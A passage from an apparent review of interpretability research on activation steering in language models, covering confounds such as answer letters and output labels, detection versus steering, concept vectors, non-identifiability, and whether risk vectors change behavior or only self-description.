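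Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, examined the opposite case, where each letter keeps the same meaning while the vector is built. They used NormBank, a collection of social norms that labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. The pairs match closely. In one, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector from taboo to expected could contain either the judgment or a push from A to C.

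To tell these apart, Gao and colleagues froze the vectors and changed what the letters meant in the test questions. The table gives the average results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift toward the original letters | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
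| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The shifts are changes in the log-probability of one answer relative to another. In the first row, the two explanations predict the same result, so the ordinary test can't distinguish them. In every other row, the vectors followed the letters more than the meanings. When "expected" and "taboo" swapped letters, the average shift toward the intended meaning was nearly zero.

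A larger test also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. Averaged over these combinations, the letter effect was larger than the meaning effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but smaller in Qwen2.5-7B. With the new labels, the vectors still pushed toward the counterpart of the original letter (X or 1 for A, and so on), but less strongly. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Much of the unintended content was therefore tied to the letters A, B and C themselves.

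Matching the pairs closely didn't prevent this, and it may have made the letters more prominent, because two sides that share the boat and the cooking differ in little except the judgment and the letter that goes with it. The researchers also read the activations just before the answer, when the model is about to output a letter. When they read them at the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. But the effect on meaning was also close to zero, so the resulting vector did almost nothing.

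The layer also matters. Vectors of equal length followed meaning slightly more than letters halfway up the models, and letters more than meaning in the later layers. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labeled bad, ok or good, the vectors followed meaning under all five new assignments of the letters. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the result depends on the task and setup. But in three of the four models they had also moved the vector from about three-quarters of the way up to about halfway, so the layer could account for some of the difference from the first dataset. On a third dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the late-layer vectors mostly followed letters again, except in Qwen, which had also been the exception before.

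To balance the letters, the researchers built a vector under each of the six possible assignments and averaged them, which helped considerably. The average vector favored meaning in Qwen, Llama and Gemma and was close to even in Mistral. Selecting a vector by its score on the original test would still have favored the contaminated one, which had a gain of 4.62 compared with 1.26 for the average vector. But when the model had to answer in words, the average vector had the larger gain, 3.91 compared with 2.85.

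This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, because balancing can remove the average push toward a letter without making the vector equally effective for every letter. Compared with random vectors, the balanced vector made the model slightly worse at telling which of two contexts made a behavior more acceptable. This is unsurprising, because a constant push favors "expected" for both the engineer and the chef.

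Persona vectors are extracted from free text, so answer letters don't contaminate them, but any stock form that the trait answers share could. A refusal vector might contain little more than a preference for certain opening phrases. A vector's effect on a multiple-choice test can also fail to carry over to free text. When Gao and colleagues reran published vectors for Llama-2, the refusal vector strongly raised the preference for the refusing option, but in open-ended answers refusal changed by −0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was indistinguishable from no change.

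### A repair that was only a label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a vector that seemed to correct a model's logical errors. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to label short inferences as entailment or contradiction. It correctly labeled "if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice" as entailment, but it gave the same label to "if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice". In the main evaluation, it identified none of the 4,957 contradictions.

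The researchers subtracted the average activation for the model's failures from the average for its successes and added the resulting vector at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the rules the model had been getting wrong, accuracy on those rules rose to 100%, and nothing else got worse.

Every item under those rules is a contradiction, though, so a model that always wrote "contradiction" would also score 100%. The switch kept the vector away from all the items that could have exposed this. Yuan and Vlachos's test, Cross-Rule Transfer, removes the switch:

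1. Find rules in the same task that the unsteered model already handles with at least 95% accuracy. Llama scored 99.6% on 500 items from two such rules, where the right answer was always "entailment".
2. Add the vector to every one of those items.
3. Measure accuracy again. It fell to 40.4%.
4. Look at the errors. Llama now labeled 298 of the 500 valid inferences as contradictions, compared with 2 before steering.

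If the vector had improved the model's logic, it should not have changed these answers. Two further experiments support the simpler explanation that it pushed the model toward one word. Adding the vector only where the model wrote its label reproduced the full recovery, while adding it only during the reasoning before the label produced none. Raising the target label's score by a constant, without the vector, gave the same accuracies as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. On one of these, a test of family relationships, accuracy stayed at 50% while Llama's answers changed from all "entailment" to all "contradiction".

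The paper is inconsistent about whether a smaller dose would have worked. Its text reports that no dose restored the contradictions without ruining the easy rules. Its table of doses and an appendix report perfect recovery between 0.25 and 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the dose in the main test. The drop to 40.4% therefore shows what this vector does at 1.5, and whether a lower dose would be safe remains open.

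There are also two accounts of how the researchers built the vector. In one, the successes were mostly entailments and the failures mostly contradictions. A vector built that way would point toward "entailment", the opposite of its actual effect. In the other, both groups were contradictions, and worked examples had helped the model answer one group correctly. The second account fits the results better. It also resembles the NormBank case, because the two groups contain the same kind of problem and differ in the label the model was about to write.

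The main result comes from a late layer of a single one-billion-parameter model, on a logic task with a one-word answer. Qwen-3.5-9B scored only 45% on the rules that were meant to be easy, so it couldn't serve as a proper second test. A personality trait has no single label token, and a vector added at a middle layer of a larger model might affect more than the final word.

The test is also better at detecting a bad vector than at confirming a good one. Yuan and Vlachos classify a vector that leaves accuracy high as a general repair of reasoning, but a vector with no effect would also leave accuracy high, and one that made every answer longer might too.

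The idea also applies to traits if we can find cases where the described behavior and the suspected confound would produce different answers. Cautious answers often decline something, so a caution vector might contain a general tendency to decline. We could offer the model a free safety inspection, which a cautious person would accept. If the unsteered model accepts and the steered model declines, the vector contains something other than caution. Buchan's test of sycophancy on both true and false statements works similarly.

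### What each remedy needs to know

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to remove unintended content from vectors without specifying any confound in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large list (131,072 for Llama-3.1-8B). The researchers compared each feature's average strength on the two sides of the contrastive data, kept the features with the largest differences and set the rest to zero. They then rebuilt the activations and computed the difference in means as usual.

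The success rate for sycophancy rose from 16% to between 20% and 26%, depending on the number of features kept, but the rate for refusal fell from 34% to between 26% and 32%. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so a single prompt changes it by two percentage points. Choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it would if the setting were chosen in advance.

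This method's selection rule helps reduce noise by discarding features with small average differences, but it keeps systematic confounds because their average differences are large, as the trait's is. In the invented example, finance at 0.8 and length at 0.5 would both rank near the top.

The other remedies can remove systematic confounds, but each depends on knowing or collecting something first:

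| Remedy | What it requires in advance | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A list of the properties to hold fixed | Properties missing from the list, and anything tied to the trait label, such as an answer letter |
| Balanced labels | The answer formats that might stand in for the trait | Other formats, and effects that vary with the letter |
| Removing a known direction | The confound and labeled examples of it | Every other confound |
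| Contrastive projection | Examples of other concepts in which the confound varies | Confounds that vary mainly in the target's examples |
| Sparse denoising | A trained sparse autoencoder, but no list of confounds | Any confound with a large average difference |

Of the methods that can remove a confound, contrastive projection requires the least knowledge of what the confound is. Choosing the other concepts still takes some of that knowledge. To remove a length confound, for example, someone must include concepts whose answers vary in length, even if they never label an answer as long or short. Matching and balancing take less work when the confound is easy to name, and they can be combined with a projection afterward.

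Removing a confound can also remove part of the trait if their directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose the directions for caution and length have a cosine of 0.6. If we remove the length direction from a unit caution vector, the vector no longer affects length directly, but its push along caution falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

Matching can cause a similar loss. If the description is "weighs downsides heavily", cautious answers should often be longer because they discuss more downsides. Matching them to the bold answers in length would discard some of the clearest examples of the trait. If the description is "prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble", length has no such connection to the trait, so matching it is much safer.

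## What does successful detection or steering prove about a direction?

Even carefully balanced data can produce a vector that misses the trait, so researchers also test the vector itself. They test detection by measuring how far the activations of new texts lie along the vector, and steering by adding the vector to the model's activations and reading what the model writes. Success on either test doesn't prove that the vector represents the trait, because a vector can work well for one and badly for the other. Even when it works well for both, a different vector might have worked just as well.

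### Why a good detector can steer badly

A detector computes a score, w·h, from the activation h and classifies the text as cautious if the score is high. The best w for detection differs from the best vector to add for steering whenever something else interferes with the signal.

A direction can detect a property perfectly and still change other properties when used for steering. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and each unit of caution adds (1, 0) to it while each unit of length adds (1, 1). An answer with caution a and length b then has the activation (a + b, b). The detector (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, so it returns exactly a, however long the answer is. But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of caution and removes one unit of length. Adding (1, 0) changes only caution, but as a detector it returns a + b, so a long, reckless answer looks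 cautious.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) apply this distinction to sparse autoencoders. They take only the decoder's vectors as representations of features, because the encoder detects features and the decoder writes them back into an activation.

Doubts about what such tests prove predate steering. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which come from a classifier trained to separate, for example, pictures of stripes from random pictures. Training the classifier on two sets of random pictures also yields a vector, so the researchers accepted a concept only if its vectors affected the image model's predictions differently from random ones. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on a control task that assigns each word an arbitrary label. A probe that learns these labels almost as well as real ones may be memorizing words rather than detecting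 something the model represents. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed information about properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

### Both tests on the same vectors

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran detection and steering tests on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, where 0.5 is guessing. They scored steering from 0 to 2 in the way that Xenos and colleagues later adopted, so a zero for the concept, relevance or fluency makes the whole score zero. The table gives averages over two layers in each model:

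| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light finetuning) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (light finetuning) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
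| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The difference in means had the highest detection score but only about a quarter of prompting's steering score. The linear probe detected concepts equally well but steered less than half as well as the difference in means, which fits the two-number example. For sparse autoencoders, choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

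Word counts alone reached 0.914, so most of the detection performance didn't require activations. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so the difference in means may partly represent GPT-4o-mini's style. The detection test partly controlled for this by including GPT-4o-mini texts that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, part of each dose may have changed the style.

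The ranking may not carry over to personality traits. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed toward individual tokens. Bas and Novak also found that steering worked about as well as prompting for personality.

Later results suggest that the weak steering had more to do with how the vectors were chosen than with adding vectors as such. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested a shift adapter, which learns its shift through training rather than computing it from averages. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.867, compared with 0.914 for LoRA, a difference of 0.047 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072). Training alone isn't sufficient, since the vector that Wu and colleagues trained only to steer came last. LoRA had scored only about 0.64 on the same model in the original benchmark, which shows that scores also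 depend heavily on the setup. This makes the comparison within the newer experiment more informative than the rise from 0.239 to 0.867.

Jørgensen and Hansen brought sparse autoencoders close to the original LoRA score, though still below prompting. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. Their result shows that some features steer well toward the concept on their label. But they could choose concepts for which they had good vectors, while someone with a written description needs a vector for that particular trait.

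Prompting is still a hard baseline to beat. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B with its own version of the steering prompts, almost identical to the original 1.075.

### Vectors for concepts with exact definitions

Mathematical concepts have exact definitions to check a vector against, unlike "caution". For instance, every field is a ring, but some rings aren't fields. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built a bank of 201 mathematical concepts and used parts of it to test what the concepts' vectors contain.

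For each concept, a Llama model wrote up to 90 short texts that used it. The concept's vector was the average activation at the last token of those texts, minus the average across all concepts. Gangloff then steered two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and expressed steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation norm.

In one experiment, Gangloff added or subtracted the vector for a general concept while the models wrote about a more specific one. The general concept's readout, meaning how far the activations of the finished text lay along its vector, followed the steering only within a narrow range of doses. This range was 0.15 to 0.55 in the larger model. In the smaller model, it was 0.36 to 0.55 for adding and 0.24 to 0.55 for subtracting. Higher doses made the text incoherent.

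Even within this range, steering changed the readout much more than it changed the text. When Gangloff inserted one sentence about the general concept into unsteered text, the readout rose by 0.15 standard deviations and a judge could tell the difference. Steering raised the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge saw almost no difference. A researcher who scored the steered text with the same vector used to steer it would have concluded that the steering worked.

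The vectors also did little where their concept wasn't already relevant. With prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the vectors raised their own readout for most concepts, but in the smaller model the concept's name appeared at most once in 10,000 words. In texts about a related concept, steering raised the name's frequency from 51 to 73 per 10,000 words. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that steering mostly promotes tokens that were already likely.

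#### The direction that writes the name

To explain the weak steering, Gangloff used the Jacobian, averaged over ordinary news text, to compute a second vector for each concept. This producing vector is the direction that most increases the score of the concept's name as the next token. If it has cosine similarity c with the recognizing vector, then moving the activation a distance α along the recognizing vector moves it only αc along the producing vector.

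For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the recognizing and producing vectors was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, close to that of two unrelated directions. At a cosine of 0.02, the recognizing vector would have to be added at 50 times the strength of the producing vector to promote the concept's name equally, and the text would become incoherent long before that.

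For 48 emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09. These are several times larger, but a cosine of 0.09 still means an angle of about 85 degrees. The difference was clearer when Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much steering raised their probability. An emotion's name had a median rank between 20 and 60. For mathematical concepts with technical names, the median rank was between 1,500 and 3,800 in the smaller model and between 16,000 and 29,000 in the larger one.

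Many mathematical names span several tokens, and Gangloff could use only the first token of those, but this doesn't explain the gap. Gangloff also checked how often a concept's vector was closer to the producing direction for its own name than to those for 11 others. Among concepts with single-token names, this happened for 78% of emotions and 28% of mathematical concepts in the larger model. The rate expected by chance is 8%.

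For persona vectors, a low cosine would be weaker evidence of failure, because a cautious answer rarely contains the word "cautious", whereas a text about rings usually contains the word "ring". A vector could make answers much more cautious without making the word "cautious" more likely, so we would also need to test its effect on choices and advice.

#### Closeness without inclusion

Gangloff also compared the vectors with word statistics, which record how often each text uses particular words and pairs of words. The word statistics separated a concept's texts from the others with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the model's vectors. A text about one concept scored higher on the vector for a closely related concept than on the vector for a distant one. But word statistics showed the same pattern, and once Gangloff removed what they could explain, the relation between vector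 scores and distance disappeared.

Neither the vectors nor the word statistics captured which concept includes which. If every field is a ring, a text about fields is also about rings, while a text about rings need not be about fields. Texts about fields should therefore score relatively high on the ring vector, and texts about rings should score lower on the field vector. Gangloff measured this with a ratio, which is 1 when texts about concept c score as high on another concept's vector as that concept's own texts do. Apart from a small correction, it works out as

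r(c → d) = (v_c · v_d) / ‖v_d‖²

Swapping c and d leaves the top of the fraction unchanged, so only the lengths of the two vectors can indicate which concept includes the other. The ratio ordered 54–59% of pairs correctly, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The models contained the information needed to tell real members of a category from near misses. A probe trained on true and false statements of the form "x is a c" could separate the two with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one, but the concept vectors could not. For example, texts about S₃, the group of all ways to reorder three objects, scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers under addition, which are an abelian group. S₃ isn't abelian because the order of its operations matters.

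A difference in means can do better with different examples. Gangloff asked questions such as whether S₃ is an abelian group, recorded the activation at the object's name, and subtracted the average for non-members from the average for members. On questions about new objects, this vector reached an AUROC of 0.82–0.89, while the original concept vectors were near chance. On ordinary texts about the objects, however, it still got at most two of the six closest comparisons right.

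The contrast used to build a trait vector should include near misses. If a description asks for caution without anxiety, a vector built by contrasting cautious texts with unrelated ones may capture only what caution and anxiety share. Contrasting cautious answers with anxious ones could produce a vector that represents the difference.

### Vectors tied to a format

Recognizing and producing a concept can even involve different parts of the model. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, had to infer relations from examples, such as opposites from "hot → cold". The tasks covered seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

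The researchers ranked the heads by causal effect and by invariance. For causal effect, they copied a head's output from an intact prompt into one with scrambled examples and checked whether the right answer became more likely. For invariance, they checked whether a head's outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. The top five heads on the two lists didn't overlap in any model, and the top twenty shared at most four.

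A function vector is the sum of the causal heads' outputs, and what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector is the sum of the invariant heads' outputs. Gangloff's is constructed differently. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular, while concept vectors were much more alike across formats.

To compare their effects, the researchers gave the models English prompts that mixed two relations, such as opposites and translation into French. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B had to continue from "salty". Without steering, it gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added vectors for opposites taken from each format:

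| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | Starts of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts also encoded that answers begin with a bracket. This resembles the answer-letter problem, but it appears only when the vector is applied to a different format. Across the other prompts, function vectors generally had stronger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors also did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already active in the model, whereas function vectors can introduce it.

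Opiełka and colleagues found that format-bound vectors look best when tested in the format used to build them. Their experiments used word puzzles, so persona vectors may behave differently, but persona vectors are usually tested on the same kind of chat question used to build them. Testing them in emails or multiple-choice questions would be more likely to reveal any dependence on format. Subbiah and colleagues found that many writing-style vectors weakened when applied to summaries.

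### Could a different vector have done the same?

Suppose that a vector passes every steering test in every format. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this still wouldn't show that it was the right one, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect. Their argument uses the approximation in which steering changes the outputs by αJ(x)v. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the outputs, so that J(x)v₀ = 0, then

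J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v + J(x)v₀ = J(x)v

Suppose a model's outputs depend only on the first two of an activation's three numbers. Adding (1, 2, 0) then has the same effect on the outputs as adding (1, 2, 50), so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two vectors, even though they point in very different directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also point out that engineers could rewrite a network's weights in different coordinates without changing its behavior. This would change the numbers in the steering vector, but they acknowledge that it doesn't give a second vector for a model whose weights stay fixed. Their argument about ordinary steering therefore depends on v₀.

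The equation is correct for a given input, within the approximation. To show that it matters in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with v, and with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it. An early version of the paper covers formality, politeness and humor, and a later one covers five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness. The trait scores under the two vectors mostly differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. This evidence is much weaker than it seems, for several reasons.

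#### Did the original vector do anything?

If v had no effect on the scores, adding something harmless to it would make no difference. The paper has no table comparing steered scores with unsteered ones, and one of its results suggests the effect was small. In the early version, random perpendicular vectors used without v had 96–101% of v's "efficacy" across the main tests.

If that percentage compares raw trait scores, it could be high even if the random vector didn't steer at all. Suppose that answers score 0.88 for formality without steering, 0.90 with v and 0.88 with a random vector. The random vector would have 98% of v's efficacy despite not changing the score. If the percentage instead compares changes from the unsteered score, random vectors steered as well as v did, and v had no special connection with the trait. Either way, the result doesn't show that two vectors produced the same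 trait.

The scores were also crude, since they were based on counts of formal or polite words and on features such as sentence length. Venkatesh and Kurapath had predicted that the scores for individual answers would be highly correlated under the two vectors, but the average correlations in the larger set of early tests ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

#### How different were the two vectors?

In the early version, Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the size of the perpendicular vector, u, so that the sum was about as long as v. For perpendicular vectors,

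‖v + u‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖u‖²

so the lengths can match only if u is small. If the sum is 1% longer than v, then u is only about 14% as long as v, and the cosine similarity between v and the sum is 0.99. The later version adds a vector of length one but doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, the cosine would be 0.995. Two vectors that are almost the same should have almost the same effect, whether or not the model has any invisible directions.

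A separate test compared how two changes to v affected the model's next-token scores. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed the scores 0.49 to 0.90 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Replacing v moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does, so a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. The ratio below 1 that Venkatesh and Kurapath take as support for their theory could therefore arise without any invisible directions.

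The later version includes more direct evidence that vectors perpendicular to v can affect the model's output. In Qwen, a perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed the next-token scores about as much as v did. A perpendicular vector has no component along v, but the model may be just as sensitive to its direction.

#### Can a vector be invisible on every input?

Because J(x) changes with the input, v₀ is undetectable in general only if J(x)v₀ = 0 for every x. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that all prompts share the same invisible directions, but they don't show it.

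Given their own figures, this assumption could easily be false. They estimate that Llama's outputs respond to 57 of its 4,096 dimensions and Qwen's to 139 of its 2,048. If no two prompts shared any of these dimensions, 72 prompts would cover every dimension in Llama, and 15 would cover every dimension in Qwen. Real prompts surely overlap, so it would take more than that. But Shafran and Geva found that the directions that matter change with the context, which makes a large set of permanently invisible directions less likely.

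The early version also compared the two vectors across several kinds of prompts, including medical and legal topics, emails and ethical dilemmas. The 24 differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, so all of them exceeded the paper's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath still describe the vectors as largely equivalent, because most of the differences were below 0.5.

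A more modest version of the claim, that success on one set of prompts doesn't single out a vector, is well supported by Braun's comparison of prompt phrasings. A vector may contain a component that has no effect in the tests but has one later. For example, a caution vector tested only on questions about savings might contain a component that changes the model's answers about medicine. More varied tests can find such a component, but no test could find one that had no effect on any input.

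### When the data can separate the concepts

Better data can also narrow down the possible vectors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sparse autoencoder variant can recover separate concept directions from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. The variant breaks down the difference between two activations, rather than a single activation, into as few concept changes as possible.

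The proof requires four things of the model and the data:

1. Activations are linear combinations of concepts, as in the linear representation hypothesis.
2. No direction for a concept that varies within the pairs is a combination of the others. There can therefore be no more of these concepts than the activation has dimensions.
3. The changes across all the pairs are varied enough to span every combination of these concepts.
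4. For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one without the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously instead of following a fixed pattern.

The autoencoder must also have exactly one slot for each varying concept, be given the average number of concepts that change in a pair, and reach the best possible solution. Under these conditions, each slot's vector matches the direction of one concept, although the order and scale of the vectors are arbitrary.

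Confounds can violate the fourth condition. Suppose caution, length and topic vary, and cautious answers are always longer than bold ones. Caution never changes without length, so the proof doesn't apply. Now suppose some pairs differ in caution and length, others in caution and topic, and the rest in length and topic. No pair differs only in caution, but each concept stays fixed in some pairs where the other two change. This satisfies the fourth condition, so we wouldn't need perfectly matched examples.

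Joshi and colleagues measured recovery by the average correlation between the learned slots and the concept labels, where 1 is perfect. The method did best on simple data that came close to meeting the conditions. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a standard sparse autoencoder trained on far more data. On real datasets, the advantage was smaller:

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Standard sparse autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
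|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated word pairs | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

These scores measure recognition, so they don't establish that the vectors steer well. When the autoencoder had more slots than there were concepts, recovery fell substantially while steering accuracy rose. Steering accuracy here meant the cosine similarity between a steered activation and its target, not a judgment of generated text.

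The researchers did generate text with one vector, for gender. Gemma-2-2B began using mostly female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with a standard sparse autoencoder's vector. They added the vector at the last layer, where the linear assumption has the strongest theoretical support, whereas persona vectors are usually added around the middle layers.

Even when the proof applies, it doesn't show which of the recovered vectors matches a written description. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each one in turn and interpreting the change in the model's text. For the gender vector, they picked the slot that correlated best with labels. If labels for caution were mixed up with length, someone could choose the wrong direction even if the method had separated the two perfectly.

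## Does the direction change what the model does or only how it describes itself?

Like the invented caution vector at the start, real vectors for risk-taking can change how a model describes itself without changing its choices.

Prompts, like vectors, can change how a model describes itself without detectably changing what it does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in studies of people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

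Questionnaires and tasks use different prompts, which could explain some of the disagreement between their results. Researchers can compare the two more closely by adding the same steering vector in both settings, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for risk-taking.

### Nine ways to build a risk vector

They compared nine recipes in four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The recipes belong to four families:

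| Family | Recipes | Risk-seeking side of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Commands or intentions for one task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" |
| Own choices | 2 | Rounds of a task in which the model itself leaned toward the riskier choice, with no description |
| Risk dispositions | 3 | Descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure" |
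| Big Five profiles | 2 | Personality descriptions associated with risk-taking that never mention risk |

The researchers measured behavior with two gambling-style tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down, and the model knows how many of them are loss cards. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the balloon can burst at any point and wipe out the winnings. The model has to commit in advance to a number of cards or pumps. The researchers didn't have it write an answer. They read the probabilities it gave to each possible number and computed

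score = log P(more than half the maximum) − log P(half or fewer)

The researchers measured self-report with two questionnaires. The BFI-44 covers the Big Five traits without mentioning risk, and they combined its scales into a profile that predicts risk-taking in people. On the DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do 30 risky things, such as taking a skydiving class.

### Comparing effects with random directions

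Kocielnik and colleagues applied each vector at a positive dose and an equal negative dose, and called the difference between the two scores the swing. Any large enough vector disturbs a model, so they also measured the swings from eight random directions in each model. They then divided each vector's swing by the standard deviation of the random swings to express its effect in control standard deviations (control SDs).

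Suppose random swings have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one model and 0.5 in another. A swing of 0.5 is then 5 control SDs in the first model but only 1 in the second. Measuring swings in control SDs matters because Qwen2.5-7B's swings on the card task varied ten times as much as Ministral-3-8B's. This rescaling cut the largest difference between models to less than a factor of two.

An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 control SDs from the random average. This threshold comes from the 99% range of a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of random directions.

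The unit works badly for DOSPERT, where rescaling increased the largest difference between models from 4.2-fold to 5.7-fold. The average DOSPERT effect size is therefore less informative than the other results.

### Self-description without the behavior

The table shows the median effects in control SDs. The counts in parentheses show how many combinations of recipe, model and task or questionnaire passed the threshold.

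| Family | Behavior | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 (11 of 16) | BFI 6.9, DOSPERT 33.4 (24 of 32) |
| Own choices | 42.1 (16 of 16) | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 (0 of 24) | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 (0 of 16) | 8.9 |

Vectors from trait descriptions (the last two families) passed in 31 of the 40 self-report combinations but in none of the 40 behavioral ones. Vectors from the model's own choices showed almost the opposite pattern. Only task instructions had a clear effect on both behavior and self-report.

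The large effects of the own-choice vectors were mostly limited to the task each vector came from. For example, one vector from the card task had a swing of 0.85 on that task and 0.12 on the balloon task. If the model started with a 50% chance of turning over more than half the cards, a swing of 0.85 centered on that point would mean a 40% chance at the negative dose and 60% at the positive one. Across the family, the vectors kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. They are unlikely to represent a general appetite for risk, and they also don't start from a written description.

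The researchers tried doses up to eight times the original, but the average behavioral effect of the trait-description vectors never exceeded 1.3 control SDs. Some individual combinations passed the threshold at high doses, mostly on the balloon task. But three of the vectors made Qwen turn over fewer cards when they should have made it turn over more.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the original texts as system prompts. Even at the highest dose, the thrill-seeking vector had only 21% of its prompt's effect on self-report and 7% of its effect on behavior. So turning the description into a vector lost most of its influence, especially on behavior. But the prompts for trait descriptions also changed self-report much more than behavior, so the use of a vector explains only part of the gap between the two.

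### Is it risk or just a larger number?

"Flip as many cards as possible" asks for risk, but it also asks for a large number. To separate the two, the researchers built twelve directions for surface cues. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards. Others covered large numbers in unrelated sentences, words for cards, the format of rating scales, and agreement with questionnaire items. The researchers removed all twelve from each steering vector and computed

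retention = swing after removal / original swing

Task instructions retained 32% of their behavioral effect (95% interval 18–47%), compared with 74% for own choices (69–80%). Most of the loss came from quantity cues. Removing two quantity directions alone reduced retention to 43%, while removing the rating format or the words for cards had essentially no effect. On the card task, the direction for "many cards" had a larger effect than the instruction to take maximum risks.

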